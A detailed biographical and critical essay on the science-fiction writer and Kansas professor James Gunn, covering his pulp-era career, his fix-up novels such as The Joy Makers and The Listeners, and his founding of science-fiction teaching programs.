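# James Gunn (1923–2020), science-fiction writer and University of Kansas scholar

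## Who was James Gunn, and how did he come to have two careers?

James E. Gunn (1923–2020) was an American science-fiction writer, editor and scholar who spent most of his working life at the University of Kansas. He published fiction from 1949 until his death, taught one of the early university courses in the genre, and at different times led its professional writers' association and its scholars' association. He is not the film director of the same name.

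Gunn first tried to live by selling stories, then spent about fifteen years in university publications and public relations, and didn't teach science fiction until he was 46. The usual short biography makes it sound as if he wrote and taught side by side from the start.

### Pulp magazines and a playwright's false start

Gunn was born on July 12, 1923, and grew up in Kansas City, Missouri, his birthplace. His parents never went to high school but loved books, he recalled in a speech, *Grand Master Award Remarks* (Gunn 2007). As a small boy he found a stash of Tarzan novels in his grandmother's back closet. In 1933 his father began bringing home pulps, the cheap fiction magazines in which American science fiction developed as a genre, starting with "hero pulps" such as *Doc Savage* and *The Shadow*. A year or two later Gunn discovered Andy's, a used-magazine store downtown where he could trade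 two hero pulps for one old copy of *Amazing Stories*, *Wonder Stories* or *Astounding Stories*. He told an interviewer in *Rewind* (Troughton 2013) that the science-fiction magazines had the same sort of adventures, but "arranged around a kernel of idea that made all the difference."

In 1937 an uncle took the 14-year-old Gunn and his brother to hear H. G. Wells lecture in Kansas City. In his tribute *James Gunn, Grandmaster* (2007), the novelist John Kessel, a former student of Gunn's, wrote that the boy shook hands with Wells. Gunn corrected this in *James Gunn* (2018), an interview with the science-fiction news magazine *Locus*. He said he had pushed to the front and held out his hand, but Wells brushed past without a look, and he added, "Life is filled with incomplete transactions."

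Gunn interrupted his studies at Kansas to serve three years in the Navy during the Second World War, then returned to finish a journalism degree in 1947. By then he wanted to write plays, and the university had staged one of his. He then did two quarters of graduate work at Northwestern University, near Chicago, "under the mistaken impression that I could be a playwright," as he said in the Science Fiction Book Club's *Interview with James E. Gunn* (2019).

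Those two quarters have caused some confusion about where Gunn earned his master's degree in English. Most biographies give Kansas, in 1951, but at least one widely read online account gives Northwestern. Kansas is right. The best evidence is Henry (1964), *Public Relations, Science Fiction Not Contradictory, Gunn Says*, a Kansas student newspaper article based on an interview with Gunn. Henry reports that he did graduate work at Northwestern, freelanced, and then returned to Kansas for the degree. SFWA, the writers' association he later led, and the Kansas Historical Society's *James Edwin Gunn* agree, and Gunn himself spoke of finishing his graduate work at Kansas. His thesis was on science fiction, and a pulp magazine serialized part of it.

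### Breaking in, at a cent and a quarter a word

After Northwestern, Gunn first planned to work in radio. He returned to Kansas City with a prospectus for a series of plays about the city's history, but the local stations weren't interested. So in 1948 he wrote a science-fiction story called "Paradox" in the third-floor rooms where he and his wife Jane were living.

Gunn followed the simple procedure for selling such a story, which was to mail the manuscript to the best magazine and, if it came back, to the next. *Astounding*, the top magazine in the field, edited by John W. Campbell, sent a polite personal rejection. *Amazing* sent a printed slip. Then Sam Merwin Jr., the editor of *Thrilling Wonder Stories*, wrote that he liked the story and would pay $80 for it. (Gunn told Troughton $70, but he gave the figure as $80 in 2007, 2008 and 2019.) When Gunn thanked him at a convention years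 later, Merwin explained that he had bought the story because anything at all literate stood out in the pile of unsolicited manuscripts.

Gunn's first sale, "Paradox," appeared in October 1949, a month after a story he sold later, "Communications," came out in the companion magazine *Startling Stories*. Reference works therefore disagree about his debut. Both stories carried the name Edwin James, his first and middle names reversed. He sold nine of his first ten stories and kept the pseudonym until 1952. By the tenth, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *top gunn*, he had realized that this was his "real work," and he signed his own name to "The Misogynist," published that year in *Galaxy*.

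Writing science fiction did not pay much. Gunn told Troughton that about half a dozen magazines had survived the war, and their editors decided what got published and what counted as science fiction. Hardly anyone published it in book form. Gunn's papers at the university's Kenneth Spencer Research Library show that *Planet Stories* paid 1¼ cents a word for "Freedom, Inc.," a 12,000-word novelette, according to the library's *Remembering James E. Gunn and His Alternate Worlds* (2021). That comes to $150, so selling one such story every month would have grossed $1,800 a year. The magazine also changed the title to "The Slaves of Venus," to Gunn's chagrin.

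Gunn's favorite length became the novelette, which is longer than a short story and shorter than a novella. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction gives the modern award limits as 7,500 to 17,500 words. His preference was partly commercial. His first two novels, both published in 1955, had taken a lot of work and earned modest money, so he decided to write future novels in pieces that he could sell to magazines first and then assemble into a book, known in the field as a fix-up. His students came to know this rule, "Sell it twice," as Gunn's Law.

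In 1951 Frederik Pohl, a science-fiction writer who was also working as a literary agent, took Gunn on as a client at the recommendation of *Galaxy*'s editor, Horace Gold. Gunn once called on Campbell in New York and mentioned that Campbell had just bought a story of his. Campbell replied that he had viewed it "mainly as space filler," but he talked to Gunn for an hour and gave him an idea for another story. Gunn wrote it, and Pohl sold it to Gold instead of Campbell because he knew that *Galaxy* needed a long lead story for an issue.

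After his master's degree, Gunn took a job in Racine, Wisconsin, as a junior editor at Western Printing & Lithographing, which produced the Dell line of paperbacks. He stayed a year and a half, his longest absence from Kansas after the Navy, according to *Russell Letson reviews Star-Begotten* (Letson, 2017), a review of his memoir. The main result of the job was a trip to the 1952 World Science Fiction Convention (Worldcon) in Chicago. Gunn ran Dell's very small science-fiction line, and he persuaded his editor-in-chief to send him there by train. Worldcon is the annual gathering of the genre's readers and professionals, and its members vote on the Hugo Awards.

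When he arrived at the convention, Gunn had been publishing for three years and had never knowingly met another science-fiction writer. Some 800 people were there, including Campbell and Pohl. Jack Williamson, whose face Gunn knew from the backs of books, stood behind him in the registration line. They became lifelong friends, and Gunn soon took over a novel Williamson was stuck on. Gunn said he left conventions vowing to go home and prove himself worthy of the company.

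He had sold four stories, so he quit his job in Racine and went back to writing full time. *James Gunn named Grand Master by SFWA* (2006), a repost of SFWA's announcement, credits him with four years as a full-time freelancer. By his own account, he freelanced full time in Kansas City from 1953 to 1955. The remaining years were presumably before he returned to Kansas for his master's.

### Fifteen years in the front office

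In 1955 Gunn joined the University of Kansas, where he taught remedial English and edited the alumni publications. (The Encyclopedia and Locus give 1958 as his starting year, but Henry's article, written much closer to the event, gives 1955.) He became assistant director of public relations in 1958 and, a year later, administrative assistant to the chancellor for university relations, responsible for explaining the university to the public. He kept teaching a writing course on the side.

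Letson thinks the university jobs let Gunn write with less worry about the state of the fiction market. That's true financially, but the jobs also took time and energy. Gunn admitted to Henry in 1964 that he was slowing down, that most of his recent work drew on things he had written several years before, and that public relations used up the same creative energy as fiction. He was open about having both careers, though. In 1961 the student newspaper ran his review of a *Galaxy* anthology, and the byline gave his full title in the chancellor's office (Gunn 1961).

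*Professor puts academic sheen on the science fiction genre* (Lowell, 2008), a student journalist's profile, connects Gunn's time in university relations with the campus protests of the late 1960s, which ended in the burning of the top floor of the student union. Gunn remembered much of the decade as a series of crises that kept him from writing and from attending conventions. He returned to Worldcon in 1968 and was writing fiction again at about the same time.

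Gunn moved from public relations to teaching through a class on science fiction. In 1969, when students at Kansas could propose their own courses, his son Christopher and a friend got the class approved with Gunn as its sponsor. At the end of that year he gave up his administrative post. He became a full-time lecturer in English in 1970 and a full professor four years later, according to the university fundraising page *James E. and Jane F. Gunn Professorship in Science Fiction Studies*.

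By this point he had two careers at once, and he seems to have liked the arrangement. People had told him that writers shouldn't teach because both jobs draw on the same energy, but he found each a relief from the other, since writing is lonely and teaching is done in company. He found teaching fun and writing hard work, and when students told him how much they enjoyed writing, he would answer, "You must be doing it wrong."

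The sources also disagree about when Gunn retired. Lowell says he retired from full-time teaching in 1993. Locus' obituary, *James Gunn (1923-2020)*, says he retired in 2010 and became professor emeritus then, but he can't have become emeritus that year, because Lowell was already calling him professor emeritus in 2008. According to the Gunn Center for the Study of Science Fiction's *A Brief History of James Gunn's Original Center*, in 2010 Gunn made Chris McKitterick, a writer who had come to his summer workshop in the 1990s, director of the research center Gunn had founded, and also handed him its teaching institute and writers' workshop. The obituary's date very likely comes from this handover. McKitterick told Lowell that Gunn was "in the office every day" between his retirement from teaching and the handover.

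### Two presidencies

Science Fiction Writers of America (SFWA) began with a letter that the writer and critic Damon Knight mailed on January 15, 1965, to all the working science-fiction writers whose addresses he could find, according to *A Brief History of SFWA* (Capobianco, 2024). Those who wished to keep receiving his mailings had to send him $3. The association keeps writers informed about their business and helps them deal with publishers, editors and agents. According to a banquet program from its early years, it had about 300 members, nearly all the active science-fiction writers in the United States and Britain. Its members also vote on the annual Nebula Awards, while the members of Worldcon vote on the Hugos.

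Gordon R. Dickson persuaded Gunn to run for president of SFWA during the 1969 Worldcon in St. Louis. Gunn won the election in 1971 and served until 1972. The record of his presidency is thin. SFWA's index to its *Bulletin* lists a July 1970 article by him on the future of the association's public relations, a field in which probably few other members had his experience. It then lists the notice of his election and three columns headed "From the President." One of those columns appeared in the same issue as an unsigned notice about a memorial fund for Campbell, who had died in 1971. The notice doesn't establish whether Gunn started the fund. He remembered discussing a memorial with Dickson and the writer Harry Harrison at a Nebula Awards gathering, but he credited Harrison and Brian Aldiss with acting on the idea by creating an award in Campbell's name.

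A later service to SFWA is better documented, though the account is Gunn's own. When Worldcon came to Kansas City in 1976, he acted as the association's liaison and spent much of the job on long telephone calls with the guest of honor, Robert A. Heinlein. The young organizers wanted to hold a comic "roast" in place of the customary dinner, and Heinlein asked why they meant to insult him. Gunn settled the matter, but a disagreement about the presidential suite followed.

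From 1980 to 1982 Gunn was president of the Science Fiction Research Association (SFRA), which brings together scholars of the genre. In his 2007 tribute, Kessel said Gunn was the only person who had led both SFRA and SFWA. Kessel was wrong about the Wells handshake in the same speech, so this claim is worth checking. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Science Fiction and Fantasy Writers Association* lists every SFWA president from Knight in 1965 to Jeffe Kennedy, who took office in 2021. SFRA's *Past Executive Committees* covers 2001 to 2023. No name appears on both lists, which supports Kessel's claim for SFRA presidents in those years. For earlier SFRA presidents, the claim depends on his word, though he was speaking to a room full of people who could have contradicted him.

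### Grand Master, in 2006 or 2007

Grand Master is SFWA's honor for a living writer's lifetime achievement. Heinlein was the first to receive it, in the mid-1970s, and it has been named after Damon Knight since 2002. The president of SFWA nominated Gunn, and a majority of the officers and participating past presidents had to approve the choice, according to *Grand Master James Gunn* (2007) on McKitterick's website. The members don't vote on the award. Gunn was a past president himself, but he was not consulted about his own nomination.

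Robin Wayne Bailey, then president of SFWA, told Gunn over lunch in the Kansas student union on November 22, 2006, that he had been chosen as a Grand Master. Gunn received the award at the Nebula banquet in New York on May 12, 2007. SFWA's awards site therefore gives both years, describing him as "named a Grand Master in 2006" and, further down the same page, as becoming its 24th Grand Master in 2007. The Encyclopedia dates all Grand Masters by the presentation. The prizes given that evening were also officially the 2006 Nebula Awards, which adds to the confusion. The best single year to use is probably 2007, when he received the award.

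The evening included Kessel's tribute and a letter of appreciation from two members of Congress from Kansas, according to SFScope's *Nebula Award Winners* (2007). Gunn told the audience that his one regret was Jack Williamson's death. Williamson, who had been in the registration line in 1952 and was also a Grand Master, had died on November 10, twelve days before Bailey's lunch.

### The last years

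The Science Fiction and Fantasy Hall of Fame inducted Gunn in 2015, when he was 91. His Kansas center and a Kansas City fan society had set up the hall in 1996, according to SFWA's *In Memoriam*. A few weeks before his death, he wrote an essay about why such honors had come so late. Kij Johnson, a novelist who taught at Kansas and helped run the center, described the essay in the Lawrence Journal-World's *James Gunn, the ‘Dad of Science Fiction,’ dies at age 97* (2020). He had told her, "The secret is to live long enough," because the odds of getting some of these awards improve with age, and she thought he was "quite dry about that."

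Gunn published a trilogy of novels between 2013 and 2017, when he was in his nineties, and a memoir in 2017. At 96 he had the energy to write for an hour or two a day, which he spent on a series of novelettes for *Asimov's Science Fiction*. He had made a page of notes before each chapter of the trilogy, but he worked out the novelettes in his head and wrote a few pages at a time. Johnson sent Gunn's final story to the editor of *Asimov's* eleven days before Gunn died of congestive heart failure in Lawrence on December 23, 2020.

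## What did he write, and what is his fiction about?

Gunn wrote most of his novels one magazine story at a time. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Gunn, James E* labels eight of his books fix-ups, from *The Joy Makers* (1961) to *Gift from the Stars* (2005). *The Joy Makers*, *The Immortals* and *The Listeners* began as three, four and six stories respectively. Gunn's Law was to sell everything twice, though the second sale could come years later. "Witches Must Burn" appeared in *Astounding* in 1956, its two sequels came out in 1969, and *The Burning*, the book that combined all three, followed in 1972.

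The practice could weaken the individual stories, because each had to satisfy a reader who had bought only one issue. MPorcius Fiction Log's *Merril-recommended stories from '58* (2024) describes reading "The Immortals" on its own. The blogger was about 40 pages into the 52-page story before he realized that some characters had been born immortal, and he guessed that Gunn was counting on readers to remember the earlier stories in the series.

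Gunn's two novels of 1955, which earned so little that he turned to this method, are space operas, adventure stories on an interstellar scale. In *This Fortress World*, the hero is up against a repressive religion of the future. In *Star Bridge*, written with Jack Williamson, an immortal Chinese man with a parrot turns out to be manipulating everyone for humanity's own good. Gunn told *Locus* that *Star Bridge* got no great reviews until a reprint reached the *New York Times*, whose reviewer thought it read more like a collaboration between Heinlein and Asimov.

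In his magazine stories, Gunn was already turning to sociological science fiction, in which a writer changes one thing about society and follows the consequences. Kessel called him a mainstay of the 1950s movement toward this kind of fiction.

### The Joy Makers

The premise of *The Joy Makers* is a working science of happiness. Gunn traced the idea to a remark in an *Encyclopaedia Britannica* article that no such science yet existed. In Smith's *Interview with 2007 SFWA Grand Master James E. Gunn*, he said he had always liked the book because it put a philosophical question into a dramatic story.

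In the first part, a private company sells happiness. Josh Hunt, who runs an electronics firm, has an ulcer, trouble with the union and a family he is tired of. Hedonics, Inc. starts advertising in his town, and its diagnostic chair cures his physical ailments in seconds for a small fee. The full contract guarantees happiness for life in return for everything the client owns and will ever earn. The company's computers then work out what job the client should take and whether to marry or have children. Hunt assumes it's a swindle, but the clients really are happy, and the staff have all passed a test for altruism. His wife signs up, which costs him half his savings. He tries to stop the company and fails, because the government is full of its contented clients. When he changes his mind and asks to join, the company refuses him, as Kirkus Reviews (1983) noted.

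By the second part, set in 2035, the state guarantees happiness and unhappiness is illegal. A man known only as the Hedonist looks after about a thousand people as their doctor, teacher, priest and policeman. According to Fantasy Literature's *The Joy Makers by James Gunn*, he trains them to make themselves happy with mental techniques called substituting, devaluing, projecting and suppressing. When these techniques fail, a woman who can't find a man gets plastic surgery and fashion advice, and a violent man gets a lobotomy. The Hedonist decides who may marry and who may have children, and nobody may write a sad story.

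He believes in all of this, and he is horrified when the ruling Council decides to replace it with "realies," artificial experiences that people can't tell from life. He thinks people have to achieve happiness for themselves, with guidance, and that no government can give it to them. He looks for allies among the other Hedonists, but the strain of keeping a thousand people happy has worn them out, and they would welcome the machines. Beth, a 19-year-old in his care who belongs to an underground movement, helps him escape to Venus.

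The last part takes place around 2150. The colonists on Venus, who have heard nothing from Earth for half a century, discover mechanical duplicates of human beings among them and send a young man named D'glas M'Gregor to Earth for help. He finds clean, empty cities where the vending machines still work. Almost all of Earth's five billion people float in cells of amniotic fluid, fed through umbilical cords and dreaming happy dreams. The computer that tends them has inherited the Council's name and mission. The duplicates on Venus are its scouts, because some people there are not yet completely happy.

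D'glas and Susan, apparently the last person awake on Earth, defeat the computer by asking whether it is happy and then ordering it to make itself happy. It then feeds itself pleasant dreams and does nothing else. As MPorcius Fiction Log pointed out, this condemns most of the five billion dreamers to death. The couple set off for Venus, but they can't be sure they have beaten the computer, because their escape could be another dream it has given them. Gunn once called this passage his favorite.

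The computer in the book does what people built it to do, so the story isn't a prophecy about computers running out of control. Long before the computer takes over, people have signed away their property, made happiness compulsory and approved the realies. The book is a criticism of happiness that comes from outside, whoever supplies it. D'glas tells Susan that it would have been "constant hell to have heaven always available for the asking."

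Several reviewers also see Hedonics, Inc. as a parody of Scientology, the movement that the science-fiction writer L. Ron Hubbard had recently founded. Science Fiction Ruminations' *Book Review* (2012) found it hard to read the first part any other way. The dates fit and the resemblance is strong, but Gunn's account of the book's origins doesn't mention Scientology.

*The Joy Makers* also shows what Gunn's method did for a novel. Its three stories came out in three different magazines in 1955, and their text barely changed for the book, apart from the quotations about happiness that Gunn added at the head of the chapters. But joining the stories changed how they read. The MPorcius blogger, who read them in the magazines, took the first for a utopian fable in favor of rule by experts and only afterward wondered whether it was satire. In the book, the two later parts show where Hunt's neighbors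 were heading. The form also let Gunn cover about 150 years without needing one hero to live through them all. According to a reader's review on LibraryThing's *James E. Gunn (1923–2020)*, Gunn didn't consider the book a classic fix-up, because he had written and sold the stories with a single novel in mind.

The plots are repetitive. A story that has to sell by itself needs its own excitement, so the second and third parts both have a hunted man, a resourceful young woman who falls in love with him and a string of escapes. *Kirkus* called the book "uneven, pulp-ish." Readers disagree about which parts are stronger. Science Fiction Ruminations liked the first best and MPorcius the second, while charlesdee (2013), in *The Joy Makers*, thought the second the weakest and admired the strangeness of the third. Some of the unevenness probably depends on which kind of magazine story the reader prefers.

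Gunn's *The Joy Machine* (1996) is a separate book, a Star Trek novel he adapted from an unproduced script by Theodore Sturgeon. Since Sturgeon wrote the script, the novel isn't good evidence of what Gunn thought about happiness 35 years later.

### The Immortals

*The Immortals* (1962) is Gunn's best-known book, according to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction. A mutation has made a few people, known as the Cartwrights, immune to aging, and a transfusion of their blood passes the benefit on to others. They have to hide from people who want their blood.

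Gunn set this premise in a society where medicine has taken over the economy. It can keep the richest people alive ever longer, but its cost ruins nearly everyone else. By the time of "The Immortals," the 1958 story that gave the book its title, ordinary people are selling their blood to hospitals for experiments, and criminals are selling hospitals the organs of their victims. The governor lives in a fortress with a moat full of piranhas. He keeps his armed followers from deserting by paying them in monthly injections of a drug made from immortal blood. Doctors work for the same reward. The hero, Harry Elliott, is a physician who hopes to earn immortality by good service, until he has to cross forty miles of open country on foot with the kind of people his hospital exploits.

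The Kenneth Spencer Research Library calls this vision of medical costs prescient. MPorcius thought it was "kind of stupid," and objected particularly to the idea that better medicine had made people sicker. Neither is an ideal judge, since the library belongs to Gunn's own university and MPorcius had read only the last of the stories. The economics are plausible enough, because whoever controls the supply of a treatment that can postpone death indefinitely can demand almost anything for it. The healing is much harder to defend. An old doctor named Russell Pearce cures people by touch, explains that aging is "mental," and makes himself young again by willpower. If that is possible, it is unclear why anyone needed the blood.

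Paramount adapted the book for ABC as *The Immortal*, a film shown in September 1969 and then a series that ran in 1970–71. Troughton credits the production with a Primetime Emmy and a Hugo nomination. The script departed a good deal from the novel, and in 1970 Gunn turned it into a separate book. He had already sold the idea to magazines, a book publisher and television.

### The Listeners

*The Listeners* (1972) is a novel about waiting. It opens in 2025 at Arecibo, Puerto Rico, where a radio-telescope project has searched the sky for fifty years without hearing from anyone. The director, Robert MacDonald, reads letters from cranks, prepares for a funding hearing and worries about morale. He works at night, and his wife Maria, who is often alone in their house, slashes her wrists. MacDonald writes his resignation but tears it up when he learns that she will live.

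Two years later, the staff pick up scraps of 1930s American radio programs coming back from the direction of the star Capella, 45 light-years away. The static contains a message. Black Gate's *Is There Anybody There?*, a chapter-by-chapter account of the novel, describes how the computer arranges the signal into a grid of dots that shows a figure and two suns. Nobody agrees about what the figure is. A preacher named Jeremiah, whose followers believe humanity is alone in the universe, sees an angel, while MacDonald sees a birdlike creature in a helmet. The president of the United States suspects a threat and wants to close the project, but he gives in and lets MacDonald send a reply.

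An answer will take ninety years. MacDonald dies, his estranged son returns to the project in 2058, and a third MacDonald is director when the answer arrives in 2118. By then the Capellans are long dead, but their automatic transmitter sends the entire record of their civilization. Gunn ends by saying that the project's computer will become at least half Capellan, though no human will notice for another fifty years.

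Sections called "Computer Runs" separate the chapters. They mix quotations from scientists, poets and science-fiction writers with news bulletins from the twenty-first century, on subjects such as population growth and three-dimensional television. Tellers of Weird Tales' *Reading List No. 1* (2021) suggests that Gunn added them for the book. If so, they were a clever way to fill the gaps between stories, the usual weakness of a fix-up. The bulletins show what has happened to the world while the project waited, and the scientists' speculations explain what the characters are trying to do. Centauri Dreams' *Remembering The Listeners* (2013) compares the effect to that of the novels of John Dos Passos, who broke up his stories of American life with newsreels and headlines.

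The human stories are weaker. Worlds Without End's *GMRC Review* found many of them "either predictable or awkwardly handled," though it thought the long time frame made the novel compelling. Jeremiah, the president and a hostile journalist each have an awkwardly sudden change of mind at the end of a chapter. Each of those chapters was first a magazine story, so it needed its own ending.

The opening story of *The Listeners* was nominated for the 1969 Nebula Award for best novelette. In 1973 the novel was runner-up to Barry Malzberg's *Beyond Apollo* for the first John W. Campbell Memorial Award, a prize for the year's best science-fiction novel. According to Black Gate, this was the closest Gunn's fiction came to a major award. The astronomer Carl Sagan, who admired Gunn, sent him a copy of *Contact* (1985), his own novel about a message from space. By Gunn's account, Sagan inscribed it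 "thanks for the inspiration of *The Listeners*."

*The Listeners* can't have inspired the idea of SETI, the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, although the publisher's blurb on PaperBackSwap says the book "predicted and inspired" SETI's creation. In a 1959 paper, the physicists Giuseppe Cocconi and Philip Morrison proposed searching for interstellar radio signals, nine years before Gunn published the first of the stories that became the novel. Gunn took much of his material from *We Are Not Alone*, a mid-1960s book by the journalist Walter Sullivan. He dedicated the novel to Sullivan, Carl Sagan and the other scientists whose work had "provided, so clearly, the inspiration and source material for this book."

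*The Listeners* may well have won SETI friends and recruits, even if it did not start the project. Gunn told Smith that Paul Shuch, the president of the SETI League, had once said the novel did more for SETI than any other book, though this is only Gunn's recollection. Gunn guessed that the book succeeded because it drew on other people's research.

### Later novels and the critics

*Kampus* (1977) is one of the few later novels Gunn didn't build from magazine stories. It came out of the student unrest he had watched from the university's administrative offices, and he told Lowell that it remained one of his favorites for that reason. He had written about campus violence before. "Witches Must Burn," published more than a decade before the fire at the Kansas student union, opens with a mob burning down a Midwestern university and killing the faculty.

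*Crisis!* (1986), another fix-up, is about how anyone could manage humanity's problems. His last trilogy, *Transcendental* (2013), *Transgalactic* (2016) and *Transformation* (2017), returned to the space opera of his first novels. Much of it takes place aboard a starship, and humans are the unruly newcomers in an old, settled galactic civilization. Gunn had spent fifty years joining stories together, and the Encyclopedia compares the trilogy's structure to Chaucer, whose pilgrims tell stories as they travel.

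The Encyclopedia's main judgment is that Gunn was at his best with "stress-ridden administrations and their administrators," and the novels support this. The most memorable characters in *The Joy Makers* are the exhausted Hedonists, who can no longer bear to be responsible for a thousand people each, and MacDonald's mail and budget are more convincing than any of the chases in the earlier books. "Powder Keg," a 1958 story that MPorcius much preferred to "The Immortals," is about an Air Force psychologist who inspects the crew of an armed space station and discovers that they have quietly turned their missiles into a ship for Mars. Gunn's interest in administrators predates his own years in the chancellor's office, since he published the Hedonist's story in 1955, before he held that job.

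The same entry criticizes Gunn because he tends to exclude women from the higher purposes of these institutions and sometimes shows them resisting the sacrifices that men make to reach the stars. There is plenty of evidence for this. In *The Joy Makers*, Gunn describes the settlement of Venus as a man's conquest of a woman: "Already he had tamed her, sweetened her breath, softened her hard bosom." At MacDonald's party in *The Listeners*, the men discuss hydrogen emissions while the women gather at the bar or in the kitchen. Beth and Susan are as resourceful as the men, as Fantasy Literature argues, but they mostly use that resourcefulness to rescue or help the men they love.

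Kessel offers a better defense of Maria MacDonald. He reads the marriage as the other half of the novel's subject, since MacDonald can't reach his own wife while he strains to hear from aliens who may not exist. This reading gives Maria a purpose in the novel, but she still has no role in the project, which by 2118 has had three directors from the MacDonald family, all men. The Encyclopedia suggests that this was typical of Gunn's generation. That excuse is more convincing for 1955 than for 1972, three years after Ursula K. Le Guin published *The Left Hand of Darkness*, which Gunn later told Smith was one of the most influential novels in the field.

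## What did he build at Kansas, and did he found science-fiction studies?

Gunn became a teacher of science fiction more or less by accident. In the fall of 1969 he was only the teacher of record for a class his son Christopher and a friend had organized, and he expected just to advise. Gunn (1996) recalled in *Teaching Science Fiction* that the students, left to themselves, would mostly have talked about which novels they liked or strayed into the troubles of the time, so he ended up supplying the background. He told himself that a regular course of his own would be about how the genre had developed.

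He got the chance a year later. When he joined the English department full time, its chair, George Worth, told him that some of the younger faculty hoped he would teach science fiction. Not every academic was so keen. In *Keeping science fiction a reality*, Gunn remembered one professor calling the field "at best sub-literary." For the new course he assigned a dozen novels and an anthology, and he wrote twelve lectures to connect them. The lectures became his history *Alternate Worlds*.

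His first course filled the auditorium with 165 students. Enrollment then fell to 150, 115, 90 and 85 before leveling off at around 50. Gunn thought this was because science fiction had lost its daring. In the 1970s its far-out reputation brought in crowds, but by the 1990s a colleague's course on the literature of baseball could outdraw it. That's plausible, though his own article includes a counterexample from Frank McConnell, who had taught science fiction to hundreds of students at Northwestern and told Gunn that his classes in California were just as large. The first Kansas classes probably also included a backlog of students who had never had the chance to take such a course. Gunn knew he was guessing, and he spent about twenty years asking for a proper survey of science-fiction teaching. He once proposed that twenty publishers contribute $1,000 each to pay for it, but only the editor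 Judy-Lynn del Rey agreed.

Gunn grew unhappy with teaching from novels because discussion of a novel usually turned into discussion of novels in general. He switched to short stories from his anthologies *The Road to Science Fiction*, eventually teaching nearly 100 in a semester. He told each class that the whole semester was a search for a definition of the genre. He went through only one story line by line, Philip José Farmer's "Sail On! Sail On!," to show students the habits experienced readers use to interpret science fiction.

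He was a fairly relaxed examiner. Some students handed in art projects, including a needlepoint version of the cover of *Alternate Worlds* and a macramé alien. One student submitted the first half of a published essay by the writer Judith Merril as his take-home midterm. Gunn gently asked him for something original, but the student turned in the second half for the final.

### Films, teachers and writers

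Gunn began filming science-fiction writers during the 1969 class, starting with Harlan Ellison, according to Chris McKitterick's archived history of the Gunn Center for the Study of Science Fiction. Over the next few years, according to Kessel, he recorded lectures by and interviews with Isaac Asimov, John Brunner, John W. Campbell, Damon Knight, Theodore Sturgeon and others. Gunn used the films for teaching and later devoted his Friday classes to showing them.

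The summer institute was for people who wanted to teach science fiction but didn't know enough about its history to feel confident. Gunn dated it to 1974. Locus and McKitterick's archived home page for the Center give 1975, but McKitterick's longer history also has 1974, so Gunn is probably right.

The institute lasted three weeks. Gunn taught short stories for three hours every morning, and his colleague Steve Goldman taught pairs of novels from a list of more than two dozen for three hours every afternoon. Gordon Dickson, Frederik Pohl and Sturgeon each came for a week. Gunn remembered that in the first week students called it the most wonderful experience they'd ever had, in the second they asked why he was working them so hard, and in the third they wondered how it could be over so soon. He and Goldman later cut the institute to two weeks by teaching through the weekends, so that people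 from far away would lose less of their vacation. After Goldman died in 1991, Gunn generally taught the stories one summer and the novels the next.

In a tribute quoted in the Center's history, McKitterick called Gunn's reach as a teacher of teachers "immeasurable," but the number of students at the institute can be roughly estimated. Gunn put its classes at between 6 and 22 people, so if it ran every summer, it taught between 120 and 440 students in its first twenty years. They came from as far away as Argentina, Denmark, China and New Zealand, and many presumably went on to teach classes of their own. The institute was small, though, and Gunn's books must have reached far more teachers than he ever met.

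Websites that McKitterick built or runs give three different starting dates for the writers' workshop. The fundraising page *James E. and Jane F. Gunn Professorship in Science Fiction Studies* gives 1982. Current advertising from the Ad Astra Institute, which McKitterick directs, gives 1983, and both of his histories of the Center give 1985. The most likely date is 1985, since those histories set out the Center's activities year by year. The workshop was a two-week residential course, with guest authors joining for the final days.

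Counting his writing courses, Gunn thought he had averaged three science-fiction courses a year over 23 years of full-time teaching, which comes to about 70. He suspected that nobody had taught more.

### A teacher with his door open

Kessel drove 1,100 miles from upstate New York to Kansas in August 1972 because he wanted to write science fiction and study literature. He knew of almost nobody but Gunn and Jack Williamson who did both at a university. On his first afternoon he made Gunn take his undergraduate thesis, which Kessel later called "quite awful." Kessel stayed nine years. Gunn directed his master's thesis and served on his doctoral committee, and the university accepted a collection of science-fiction stories for each degree.

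When Kessel came by the office, Gunn would stop typing, give him whatever time he needed and then calmly go back to work. He told Kessel that stories are not written but rewritten, and pushed him to "think more and emote less." Kessel wanted to reduce the differences between science fiction and mainstream writing, but Gunn thought that giving up those differences would sell out the genre's birthright. Kessel came to appreciate the argument, though 35 years later he still didn't accept Gunn's high opinion of Tom Godwin's story "The Cold Equations."

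This account comes from a speech at an award banquet, where nobody would expect criticism. But Kessel admitted that the relationship was "not always an easy" one. His career supports the rest of the account, because he became a novelist and a professor at North Carolina State and said he had wanted Gunn's job. He also named the novelists Pat Cadigan and Bradley Denton as Gunn's students. McKitterick, who moved to Kansas in 1992 to study with Gunn, was another.

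### The Center and its money

Gunn ran his films, courses and institute for more than a decade without any formal organization before the university approved a Center for the Study of Science Fiction. Sources disagree about the year. John Greyshaw's obituary, *James E. Gunn, 1923-2020*, gives 1970, Locus' *New Gunn Center Director* gives 1982, and McKitterick has used both 1982 and 1983.

University letters that McKitterick quotes in his history show that the Center dates from December 1982. On November 1, 1982, a vice chancellor, Frances Degen Horowitz, wrote that the Center would be administratively under the university's Center for Humanistic Studies. On January 10, 1983, another administrator, George Woodyard, informed Gunn that the Kansas Board of Regents, which governs the state's universities, had approved the request at its December meeting. Greyshaw's date fits Gunn's first regular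 course, which came before the Center existed.

The letters also show that the university risked little, offering some start-up funds and then about $2,000 to $3,000 a year for at most five years. If Gunn hadn't raised an endowment by then, support would probably end and the Center would "remain a paper organization."

The endowment came from his family. In March 1991 his brother Richard, a retired physician, set up a fund for the Center, and Gunn renamed it the J. Wayne and Elsie M. Gunn Center after their parents. That was about three years after the university's money should have run out, and McKitterick's history doesn't explain how the Center managed in between. Gunn wrote that Richard later left half his estate to the Center and the other half to a lecture fund in English. (The Lawrence Journal-World's *Brother’s gift advances genre at KU’s science fiction center* instead describes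 a bequest divided between English and the School of Medicine.)

The Center became the home of two awards. Harrison and Aldiss created the John W. Campbell Memorial Award, and Gunn brought it to Kansas in 1979, where he presented it at a yearly conference on teaching and writing science fiction. The conference added the Theodore Sturgeon Memorial Award for short fiction in 1987.

Gunn did a great deal to enlarge the university library's science-fiction collection, but he did not start it. It began in 1969 with an annual gift from an alumnus, Larry Friesen, according to the Spencer Research Library's *Science Fiction Collections*. Gunn gave books and magazines and persuaded others to do the same. The library received deposits from SFWA and SFRA through him, and he was largely responsible for many gifts from individual writers. The library now holds several hundred oral-history tapes and the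 papers of Sturgeon, A. E. van Vogt, Cordwainer Smith and Kessel, among others.

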